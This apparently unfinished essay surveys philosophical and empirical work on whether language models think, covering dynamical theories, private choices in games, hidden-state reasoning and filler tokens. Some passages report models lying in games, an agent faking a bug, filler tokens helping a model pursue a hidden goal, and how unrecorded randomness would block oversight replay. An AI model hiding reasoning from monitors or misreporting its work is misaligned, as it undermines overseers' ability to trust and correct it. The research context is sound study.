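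A written chain of thought has the right kind of structure, since English sentences are made of recombinable parts. But the model produces each sentence by running forward passes, and the grammar of the text doesn't show whether those passes used that structure. A model could produce a valid argument by applying a rule of inference or by completing a familiar pattern.

Fodor's criterion doesn't exclude neural networks, because a network could implement a system of symbols, as the circuits of a pocket calculator do. Others think that even requiring a network to implement symbols is too strict. Bechtel describes a 1990 paper in which Tim van Gelder argued that a network may get the benefits of structure without separate symbols. A single vector could encode the whole thought that John loves Mary, and later steps could respond to who loves whom, even though no section of the vector is the symbol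 for John.

### Thinking as change over time

In a 1995 paper, van Gelder made the more radical proposal that cognition may be the change over time in a set of quantities that affect one another, rather than computation. This dynamical hypothesis is the closest philosophical source for the idea that a looped model is thinking as its hidden state evolves.

His main example is the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. The engine had to turn a flywheel at a constant speed even when its load or its steam pressure changed. A computer could do this by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction, adjusting the steam valve and starting again. Watt instead had the flywheel turn a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the valve.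 When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder describes the motion of the arms with an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, and ω is the engine's speed. The constants are the gearing (n), gravity (g), arm length (l) and friction (r). The first term is the outward push from the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is the friction that stops the arms from swinging forever. The angle also changes ω by moving the valve. All of this happens at once, so the governor doesn't measure the speed in one step and calculate a response in the next.

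Van Gelder claimed that brains may work more like a governor than like a computer, not that the governor thinks. Animal cognition happens in real time, where late responses are useless, and in a body and surroundings that scientists already describe with equations of this kind. Some behaviour also fits such equations very well. If you wag your two index fingers in opposite directions and gradually speed up, they eventually switch to moving in step. Scott Kelso and colleagues predicted this and related effects with one equation for the timing difference between the fingers.

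Van Gelder's test for a dynamical system is whether its behaviour depends on distances between its states. In a conventional program, two symbols are either the same or different, with no distance between them. Huginn's hidden state is a list of numbers, and the next state depends on their exact values. Huginn also starts from random states, which makes it more likely to settle on the same result wherever it begins. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points, and van Gelder suggested that attractors might correspond to mental states such as recognising something.

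A written chain of thought fits this picture less well, because the model ends each step by selecting one token from a fixed list. A single forward pass does move through a space of vectors, but it follows a different rule at each layer and stops after a fixed number of layers.

But the hypothesis can't establish that a looped model thinks. Van Gelder took it as given that people and other animals are cognitive and set out to explain how they work, leaving aside what makes something cognitive. The solar system is a standard example of a dynamical system, and it doesn't think. So even if all thinking is the evolution of a state over time, not every evolving state is thinking.

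A looped model also differs from the governor in a way that matters to van Gelder's argument. The governor and the engine influence each other continuously. Huginn takes in its text, loops with that input held fixed, and affects nothing outside itself until it produces a token. How long a loop takes doesn't affect the result. In these respects Huginn is like the computer in van Gelder's contrast, which takes an input, performs a series of operations and delivers an output.

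Another objection is that to think about Texas, a system needs a representation of it, something inside the system that stands for Texas and that it can use when Texas is nowhere near. Van Gelder argued that the governor has no representations. His reasons were that engineers explain how it works without mentioning them, and that the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine determine each other at every moment, a relationship too subtle to describe as one standing for the other. If he was right, the governor is a poor model for answering questions about distant cities.

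Bechtel replies that the governor does have a representation. The angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed in a form that the valve linkage can use, and Watt added the arms for this purpose. The angle lags slightly behind the speed and also affects it, but a representation can be late or wrong, and it can represent something it helps to change. This reply is convincing, but it means that even a device as simple as a governor can represent something, so finding that a hidden state represents something is weak evidence of thinking.

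Mitchell argues in *Theories of structure versus theories of change* that an account of cognition needs both kinds of theory, and that the main task is to understand how structures that process information can emerge in dynamical systems. Looped models also need both kinds of account. A plot of Huginn's state settling down would look the same whether the model had solved the problem or arrived at a guess. To know whether the loops are steps in reasoning, researchers need to find out what the states encode and how each loop uses the previous state.

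### Thinking in words

If some thinking takes place in language, the written chain has a stronger claim to count as thinking than the loop does. Peter Carruthers has defended the view that some thinking does take place in language. In his 2002 version, the mind has many specialised systems, such as those that deal with the layout of a space or other people's behaviour, and sentences in inner speech combine their outputs. The sentences are then part of the thinking and not just a report of it.

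Carruthers relied on an experiment that Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson published in 1999. Adults watched someone hide an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one coloured wall, were turned around until they were disoriented, and then had to find the object. The shape of the room narrows the choice to two opposite corners, and only the coloured wall distinguishes them. People normally find the right corner easily, but when they had to repeat a recorded speech aloud while searching, they tended to search both corners about equally, as if they could no longer combine shape with colour. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect. Later experiments weakened this evidence. People did better while repeating speech if they had clearer instructions, and some animals can combine the two kinds of cue without language.

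On Carruthers's view, the written chain is the obvious candidate for thinking, because it is the only one of the three cases with whole sentences. But human inner speech is silent, so a hidden process can still be in words. CODI trains a model's hidden states to resemble those of a model that has just read the written steps, and the resulting states might encode something close to sentences. Whether a loop thinks in words therefore depends on what its vectors contain.

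The written chain of thought also faces an objection. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, "Dallas is in Texas" in a chain of thought means something to the reader but has no literal meaning as the model's own sentence. One reply is that words get their meaning from the community that uses them, so a model's words can be meaningful in the same way as a technical term used by someone who barely understands it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply.

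A stronger claim, that all thinking needs language, conflicts with evidence from people. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews this evidence. Part of it comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Some people with the most severe form can hardly speak or understand sentences, yet can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, work out what other people believe and play chess. Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three people with severe aphasia who could not reliably tell who did what to whom when a sentence would still make sense with its two nouns swapped. All three could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered.

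Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. The areas that respond strongly when someone reads or hears sentences respond little or not at all when the same person does sums, solves logic problems or keeps a set of locations in mind.

The people with aphasia had learned to speak long before their injuries, so language may have helped them acquire these abilities, but they did not need language to use them. The absence of words alone is therefore no reason to deny that a looped model is thinking. The patients' arithmetic is a clear case of thinking because they can solve new problems of many kinds, so the absence of words does not count in the model's favour either.

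Fluent text is not enough to show that a model is thinking. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds* quotes Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, who distinguish a model's skill with language from its knowledge and reasoning. On their view, a well-written chain of thought is mainly evidence of skill with language.

### Does a thinker have to be rational?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, give an argument that doesn't depend on whether a model uses words. It has two premises:

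1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

Together, these premises imply that ChatGPT doesn't think, because if it did, it would be both rational and not rational. A system is "rational" here if it mostly makes correct inferences, meaning that the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

To support the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang ask us to imagine someone whose beliefs are never supported by any of their other beliefs. They argue that it would be better to call this individual a non-thinker than an extremely irrational thinker. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang support the second premise by claiming that any beliefs ChatGPT starts from concern statistical patterns among words, whereas its conclusions concern the world. For example, the tendency of "Austin" to follow "the capital of Texas is" would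 be a fact about English text, not about Texas.

The second premise is open to doubt, because what people write is often good evidence of how things are. You can learn geography from an atlas, for example. The Dallas experiment raises a further problem, because it doesn't show whether the Texas features represent the state of Texas or only the word "Texas". If they represent the state, the model correctly inferred the answer from Dallas being in Texas and Austin being the capital of Texas. If they represent only the word, Stoljar and Zhang's point stands.

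Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise. A system that is irrational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense makes incorrect inferences, but these are still inferences. Making inferences is a form of thinking, so an irrational system thinks. Similarly, a maths teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil reasoned, but badly.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a bad inference still counts as an inference under very different theories of inference. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and can be wrong about that. Cameron Buckner sets a much lower bar and counts some judgements of similarity as inferences. His example is a group of lions that learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. Gottlieb and colleagues add a lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked,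 but who still made an inference.

This refutes the first premise as a general rule, but it doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang's case. They ask what grounds anyone would have for saying a system has beliefs if those beliefs never fitted its evidence. The teacher can call the pupil's step an inference because the pupil gets so many other steps right.

A system might also be neither rational nor irrational because it doesn't make inferences. A rock is like this, and so is a mind that only makes associations, such as going from "Paris" to "France" because the two are linked. Gottlieb and colleagues count association as thinking, and they argue that if language models think, they probably do so only by association.

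One way to test whether a step from one thought to the next is associative is to look at what can change it. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it, even after learning that somebody had poisoned the food. The explanation gives them a good reason to stop feeling ill, but it doesn't remove the association. Extinction, which means meeting the smell many times without the sickness, can remove it, and so can counterconditioning, which means pairing the smell with something good. If only these two methods, and not reasons, can directly change a step, then the step is probably associative.

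Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to the ways of changing a language model's behaviour:

- **Further training on text** works like extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until it has seen enough text in which other words come next.
- **Training on human ratings** works like counterconditioning. If reviewers give low scores to replies like "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing them.
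- **Changing the temperature**, a setting for how randomly the model picks its words, affects all of its output and doesn't target any particular step.
- **Giving it information in a conversation** looks like offering a reason. But a conversation leaves the model's weights, its trained parameters, unchanged. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights. The model therefore can't come to believe what it reads, and what it doesn't believe can't be its reason for anything.

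The last point is the weakest. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 and then asks about 4, a model can answer 9. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this looks like learning and not much like association. Their definition of thoughts includes momentary judgements as well as lasting beliefs. When you add up a bill in your head, you keep a running total for a few seconds to use in the next step, and you may never form a lasting memory of it. A model's hidden states and cache change with every token it reads, and a looped model's state changes with every loop, while the weights stay the same. If some of these states are judgements, a conversation can give a model reasons without further training. Gottlieb and colleagues leave this possibility largely unexamined, even though a model's weights are fixed during all the computation between a question and its answer.

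Neither position favours loops over text. Stoljar and Zhang's argument concerns what a model's evidence is about, which adding loops doesn't change. Gottlieb and colleagues' argument is about training, and looped models learn from text in much the same way as other transformers.

### How the accounts judge the three cases

"Open" marks answers that depend on facts nobody has yet established.

| Criterion for thinking | Single forward pass | Written chain of thought | Loops in vectors |
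|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves like a thinker (Turing) | Depends only on the answers | Depends only on the answers | Depends only on the answers |
| States play the right causal role (functionalism) | In part: a few short steps | Open: does the text affect the answer? | Open: does each state affect the next as a step? |
| Structured thoughts, and steps that use the structure (Fodor) | Open: evidence is mixed | Structured text; open whether the steps use the structure | Open: one small model recombined facts better |
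| State evolves over time (van Gelder) | Barely: few steps, and the rule changes | In part: each step ends in a discrete token | Yes, but this doesn't show that it thinks |
| Language carries the thought (Carruthers) | No sentences | Yes, if the words mean something to the model | Open: do the vectors encode sentences? |
| Mostly correct inferences (Stoljar and Zhang) | No, they argue; open whether its states concern the world or only words | Same | Same |
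| Association is enough (Gottlieb and colleagues) | Yes, if its states are mental states at all (open) | Same | Same |

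## Does a thought require a private choice that lasts over time?

If you ask a friend to think of rock, paper or scissors without telling you which, your friend picks one and remembers it until you ask. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, ask whether a chatbot can do the same. In their test, the user tells the chatbot to choose silently, waits for it to say it has chosen, and then asks what it chose. If the chatbot had already chosen, one answer should now have a probability close to 100%. If all three answers are still likely, the chatbot chooses only as it writes its answer.

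They illustrate this with a conversation in which ChatGPT-4 claimed to have made a decision. When they continued it three times from the same point, ChatGPT-4 gave different choices. If a conversation with a person could be replayed this way, someone who had really made a choice would give the same answer every time.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had made the same point about 20 Questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If the user gives up and asks a chatbot for its object, it names one that fits its earlier answers, but regenerating the reply sometimes produces a different object that also fits.

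### Measuring a silent choice

Jahrens and Martinetz define a thought as hidden information that affects the output and is not a deterministic function of the visible input. A deterministic function always gives the same result for the same input. They include this condition to separate thoughts from reflexes, biases and character traits, which are more fixed. Their measure is conditional mutual information:

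I(State; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | State, X)

X is the conversation so far, Y is the next output, and State is everything inside the model. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The formula gives how much less uncertain you would be about the next output if you could look inside the model.

If your friend is equally likely to have chosen any of three options, the conversation leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the choice. Looking inside your friend's mind would remove all of it, so the result is 1.58 − 0 = 1.58 bits. Your friend might instead only lean towards one option, with an 80% chance of naming it and a 10% chance of naming each of the others. If each option is equally likely to be the favourite, looking inside would still leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so the result is 1.58 − 0.92 ≈ 0.66 bits.

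A standard transformer scores zero. Its hidden states and cache are computed from the text, so they add no information for someone who already has the text and the model. If its three answers are equally likely, the score is 1.58 − 1.58 = 0. Randomness enters only when the model samples a token, which then becomes part of the text. A model that strongly prefers rock also scores zero, because it has the same preference in every copy of the conversation.

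The result depends on what X includes. Suppose a chatbot writes "scissors" in notes that the user can't see. The state could hold up to 1.58 bits if X is only the user's view of the conversation, but it holds none if X is everything the model has read, including the notes.

### One model for many speakers

Jahrens and Martinetz have a second argument, which they say would apply even if deterministic thoughts counted. A language model learns from text by many people, who may continue the same opening in different ways. Suppose that after this exact conversation a third of people would say "rock", a third "paper" and a third "scissors". The model is trained only on the words, which don't show what each person had in mind. It predicts best by giving each answer a probability of one third, and training would penalise it for settling on one. It therefore learns the spread of answers across the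 population, not the behaviour of one person who has made a choice.

They argue that this also wastes computation. If a maths problem has two promising solutions, the model must prepare for both until it writes down which one it is using, or risk sampling the one it prepared for less. Only after writing down its choice can it devote all its computation to that solution.

This argument is strongest for the first stage of training, on ordinary text. Later stages reward models for good answers, and those rewards don't have to preserve the population's spread. A lasting choice doesn't have to be random. For example, a developer could train a model to choose according to the number of letters in the user's first message. The choice would vary between conversations, could exist before the user asked about it, and could stay the same if the question were reworded. It would still score zero on the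 formula, because anyone with the text and the model could work it out.

### Giving each conversation its own choice

Jahrens and Martinetz propose starting each conversation with a random vector. Developers would train the model so that each vector always leads to the same unspoken choice, however the conversation continues. Different vectors could lead to different choices, in proportions that still match the population on average, but within one conversation the model would behave like one person.

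They also propose feeding information from late layers back to early ones, as recurrent architectures do, so that the model can build on a decision for more steps than it has layers. They think developers could add this to existing models, because the feedback would need to carry only the decision, not the whole context.

One objection is that software can already fix the random numbers used for sampling, which would settle every choice in advance. Jahrens and Martinetz reply that such a choice is fragile, because changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" might change the answer even though the two questions mean the same thing. This is a good reply, but it makes stability the important property, and the letter-counting model could be stable without any randomness.

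Jahrens and Martinetz left testing their proposal to future work, but others have since tested parts of it. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a random string at the start of each example. In one task, the model had to name two items and then the parent they shared, so it needed to settle on a parent before writing the items. The trained models gave varied, valid answers even when they always picked the most likely token. The researchers conjecture that the string lets a model settle on one idea in advance instead of working on many at once, much as Jahrens and Martinetz had hoped. But the outputs were short, so the experiment doesn't show that a choice can last through a conversation.

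Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested longer exchanges. They told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which number it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, even with random sampling switched off. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its answers close to the first one it gave. Changes fell from 37% to 14% of turns, but 95% of the games still contained at least one change. The training used no random vector, so it tested only part of the proposal.

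### Has the model changed its mind?

Luo and colleagues interpret the changing answers as shifts in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model may not have made a choice that could change. Each new question alters the text and therefore the model's state, so a later answer doesn't show what the model had chosen earlier. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of assuming otherwise "deferred commitment".

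To test the objection, Shkolnikov told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models spread their answers across the ten options. When the prompt instead specified option 8 as the secret choice, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%, and its answer almost never changed. These models could therefore retain a choice reliably once it was in their text.

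*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the game so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle". If the player guesses Z, the host must say no for "planet" and yes for "puzzle". A model that sees only the public conversation has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same probabilities for its reply. The researchers conclude that such a model can't guarantee both that the conversation leaves its secret undetermined and that its replies fit one fixed secret.

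The proof assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same conversation. A host that always played "planet" would never contradict itself and would not have to reveal its word. The argument therefore rules out only a fresh choice that can differ between identical conversations.

In practice, models without private notes rarely gave consistent answers about their secret word. Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of it. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word. Four open models confirmed their own word and rejected all the others in only 2% to 12% of games. The figure was 82% to 98% when the models could keep their hidden written reasoning between turns.

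A game with Google's Gemini 3 shows why keeping the reasoning from one turn to the next matters. A summary of the model's hidden reasoning gave its secret word as "GALAXY". When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no. Gemini had made a private choice, but it didn't last until the next turn.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports the most recent test, five games played against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. In each game, ChatGPT had to think of a five-digit number and, after each guess, report how many digits were in the right place and how many were right but misplaced. It claimed every time to have chosen a number, but in every game its answers became contradictory between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when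 the player guessed it, ChatGPT replied that only two of the digits were right.

Consistent answers wouldn't have proved that the model had a number, either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has no secret number and answers each guess by picking at random from the numbers still possible. Its games averaged 5.92 guesses, the same as an honest host's. To show that a number existed from the start, a service would need something like their proposed fix, which stores the number outside the model and publishes a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess.

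Some newer services do let models keep private notes, where a model can record its choice for later turns. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models retain their earlier reasoning by default and that OpenAI lets developers pass reasoning on to later turns. Jahrens and Martinetz accept that hidden written reasoning solves the problem of choosing, but they wonder whether having to put decisions into language limits abstract thought.

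Whether a choice exists also affects what counts as a lie. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) required models playing 20 Questions to write down their selected object in a separate field at every turn. When a model then denied every possible object, it contradicted its own record. A chatbot that claims to have chosen silently may also be saying something false, but it may not have made a choice that it could be hiding.

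### Making up your mind and working something out

The experiments support the claim that chatbots without private notes don't silently make new choices and keep them. Whether this means they can't think depends on whether thinking requires such choices, and a definition that requires them has some strange consequences.

Coconut feeds its hidden states back in as input, but the question determines each of these vectors, so Coconut scores zero, as a single pass does. Adding more deterministic loops would not change this. A person who works out 17 × 24 without mistakes also scores zero, because the question determines the answer, yet mental arithmetic is an ordinary example of thinking.

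The definition also makes thinking depend on what the observer knows. If human brains are deterministic, an observer who knew a person's starting state and everything that had ever affected them could predict each of their thoughts, and the person would score zero too. It would be odd if the observer's knowledge meant that the person wasn't thinking.

A device that doesn't think can get a high score. For example, a sealed box could pick rock, paper or scissors at random and print the result when someone presses a button. It would hold 1.58 bits of hidden information that affects its output, as much as a friend who has silently chosen.

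The definition identifies a private commitment, which is a lasting choice that an observer can't work out from the visible text. This requires randomness or input the observer hasn't seen. Extended processing is a different property, a long series of steps in which each uses the result of the one before. If the series is longer than the model's stack of layers, the model needs recurrence or written text to complete it. Of the two properties, Coconut has only extended processing and the sealed box has only private commitment.

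People use "think" both for making a commitment, as in "think of a number", and for working through a series of steps, as in "think it through". Neither seems necessary for everything we call thinking, but solving a problem is at least as central a case as picking a number, and it doesn't require a random choice. Gottlieb and colleagues and their opponents don't require one either, since they disagree about rationality and association. Jahrens and Martinetz's argument therefore shows that a standard chatbot lacks one ability that people have, but it doesn't show that the chatbot can't think.

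### Replaying the conversation

The zero score is useful for oversight. If a model's state is a function of its text, anyone with the model and the full text can rerun it and recover every hidden state, apart from small rounding differences between computers. An investigator could return to the moment when a chatbot claimed to have chosen something, examine its state there, and try different questions from that point. This is an inference from the definition, not a result that Jahrens and Martinetz report.

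The text has to be complete, including hidden instructions, private reasoning and anything the model read from other software. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a related conclusion using control theory, the study of how to monitor and steer changing systems. It finds that current transformers trained on text are "observable", meaning that an outsider can work out their internal state from their output, but that they are no longer observable if someone adds undisclosed prompts.

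Looping alone doesn't prevent replay, because a deterministic looped model computes the same vectors when rerun. An exact replay of Huginn would also need the random numbers that its loops start from, although these should make little difference to the result. An unrecorded random vector that determined the model's choices would be a bigger problem, because an investigator could rerun the conversation but couldn't tell which choice the model had originally made. A memory that lasts between conversations would cause the same problem if nobody saved it or the text that produced it.

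Developers could avoid this by saving the random input. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes adding a random 64-character string to a model's instructions, which varied the output about as much as moderate random sampling did. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to write a random string and base its choices on it. In both cases the randomness is in the text, so a full log would contain it. A service could therefore keep a choice secret from the user while leaving a record for an investigator, who would still have to work out what the numbers in the recovered states mean.

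## Do hidden states carry out the reasoning, or does the written text?

Models usually do better on hard problems when they write out their working first, and there are at least three possible explanations. The model may reason through the written text, as you use notes to multiply two long numbers on paper. It may reason in its hidden states, with the text showing only part of that reasoning. Or it may benefit from the extra passes through its layers, whatever it writes. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) treats these as competing hypotheses and argues that researchers should assume the hidden-state explanation unless a task gives them reason not to.

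### An experiment to tell them apart

Wang proposes comparing six versions of the same task. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, with "Dallas is in Texas" as the written step, they could be:

- leave the model alone;
- change the written step to "Dallas is in California";
- replace the written step with an irrelevant sentence of the same length;
- swap Texas for California in the hidden states;
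- make an equally large but irrelevant change to the hidden states;
- give the model more computation without touching the sentence or the states.

If the written text carries out the reasoning, the edited sentence should lead to "Sacramento", and the irrelevant sentence should not help. If the hidden states carry it out, the internal swap should lead to "Sacramento" even while the sentence still reads "Dallas is in Texas". If computation is what matters, the last version should bring most of the benefit of written reasoning. Wang also wants researchers to record when the model settles on an answer, because a model that settles before it writes the relevant step can't have got the answer from that step.

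In Wang's trial of this approach, hidden-state methods did best on school maths, written plans on questions that require looking things up, and extra search on harder maths. The margins were only about two to three points, and Wang had grouped the tasks beforehand by which method was expected to do best, so the hypotheses are more useful than the results.

The hypotheses also overlap, because text in a transformer can affect the answer only by changing later hidden states. So if editing a sentence changes the answer, the experiment shows only that those hidden states depended on the sentence.

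Claims about hidden states also need different amounts of evidence. An intermediate result is decodable if a researcher can recover it from the hidden states, but this doesn't show that the model used it, because hidden states can contain information that doesn't affect the answer. The model uses a result causally if changing the result changes the answer. Several results form an ordered sequence if each one comes after the previous one and depends on it.

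### Unspoken steps inside a single pass

The Dallas experiment met the causal standard for one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the same idea on many prompts and three Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. It measures how a small change to a hidden state h at layer ℓ alters the final-layer hidden states at the same position and later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

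J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

word scores = softmax(W × normalise(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for tokens. The averaging is meant to separate concepts the model could express in many contexts from whatever happens to affect the next word in one prompt. The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the hidden state. The "J-space" is the part of a hidden state that can be written as a combination of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

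One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this, swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

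The spider direction might contain a little of the number eight, in which case swapping it would have changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model had used "spider" before it had an answer.

The researchers then built a fuller representation of each unspoken step without using the lens and split it in two. The part inside the J-space held only 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they held the J-space part fixed. Much of the model's information about the spider therefore had little effect on the answer.

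A test with passages of Spanish prose shows even more clearly that information can be decoded from a model's hidden states without being used for the task. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or check it for a sudden change of language. For each task, the researchers then swapped Spanish for French in the hidden states. The model now named French as the language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence in the middle. The lens alone would not have revealed this difference between the tasks.

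There is also some evidence that a model can carry out dependent steps in order within one pass. When Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without written working, 21 reached the top of the lens readout first, then 42, then the answer, 49. Interventions at those depths confirmed that these three steps affected the result. But models don't always work in this order. Liu and colleagues could decode the answers to four-step factual questions before the first intermediate step. Arithmetic may depend more on working in order, because a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to that particular sum.

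### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of the human mind. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace makes it available to many of them at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts deliberately planning where to go shopping with the unnoticed adjustments that keep you upright.

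Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does several of the same jobs. The model can report what is in it and, to some extent, control it. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" was the lens's top-ranked word. Different processes can also use the same content. Replacing France with China in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, though, these swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They were most reliable with countries and worked poorly with number words, so either the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens represents them badly.

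The claim is about function, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. They point out that the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop between regions, which a single pass through the model lacks. They did not find clearly separate specialised modules, and they are unsure whether concepts compete for the J-space as sharply as the theory says they do in the brain. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close parallels and their limits, and propose further tests from neuroscience. The commentary draws on discussions with one of the paper's researchers.

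The J-space offers suggestive evidence that the model thinks in words, but the method favours that result. The lens has one direction for each token, so it can find only concepts that have a token to name them. It also returns an unordered list of words, so it can't show whether the model's states have the structure that Fodor required of thoughts.

A training experiment gives better evidence that a model's silent reasoning uses the same representations as what it would say if asked. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it on other tasks without asking it to reflect. In a test where an agent had faked a software bug and the model had to summarise its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the model's internal directions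 for words such as "honestly" and "truth" raised the score back to 0.22. In a second test, the same kind of removal undid only part of the improvement.

### Tokens with nothing in them

If extra computation explains the benefit of written reasoning, meaningless text should help too. Early results were discouraging. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer could use rows of meaningless tokens on problems that split into parallel parts, but only after special training. More recently, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 have improved with meaningless text without such training.

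Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 large models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. The models had to answer immediately, after ten solved examples. In the filler condition, a count from 1 to 100 stood between each question and its answer. These are some of the results:

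| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic with filler, but the researchers warn that this result may be skewed because the model's interface doesn't let them insert filler into its reply. GPT-5.5 got nearly everything right without filler, so its score had little room to improve. The study also found that filler can help a model meet a simple hidden goal alongside its visible task.

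The effect of filler tokens depends on their content as well as their number. The researchers tried 17 kinds, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals. With Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. In a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, lists of fruits or colours cut accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, because the model gave rambling answers instead of short ones.

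The researchers had Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code to find out what the filler was doing. Filler made of animal names helped a lot, while filler made of Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. Copying hidden states from the animal filler into a run with Fibonacci filler, anywhere in roughly the first third of the layers, closed over 90% of the gap. The states at the filler positions therefore affect the answer, but they need not contain work on the question. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when the researchers stopped its positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question. A better score with filler is therefore weaker evidence of silent reasoning than it seems.

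Inserting filler is also an imperfect test of Wang's computation hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about serial computation and filler doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. Wang counts filler results in favour of the hypothesis, but they are little evidence of whether a longer chain would be enough without meaningful text. Baherwani and colleagues add that the gains from filler are small compared with those from real written reasoning on the same problems.

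### What the written text leaves out

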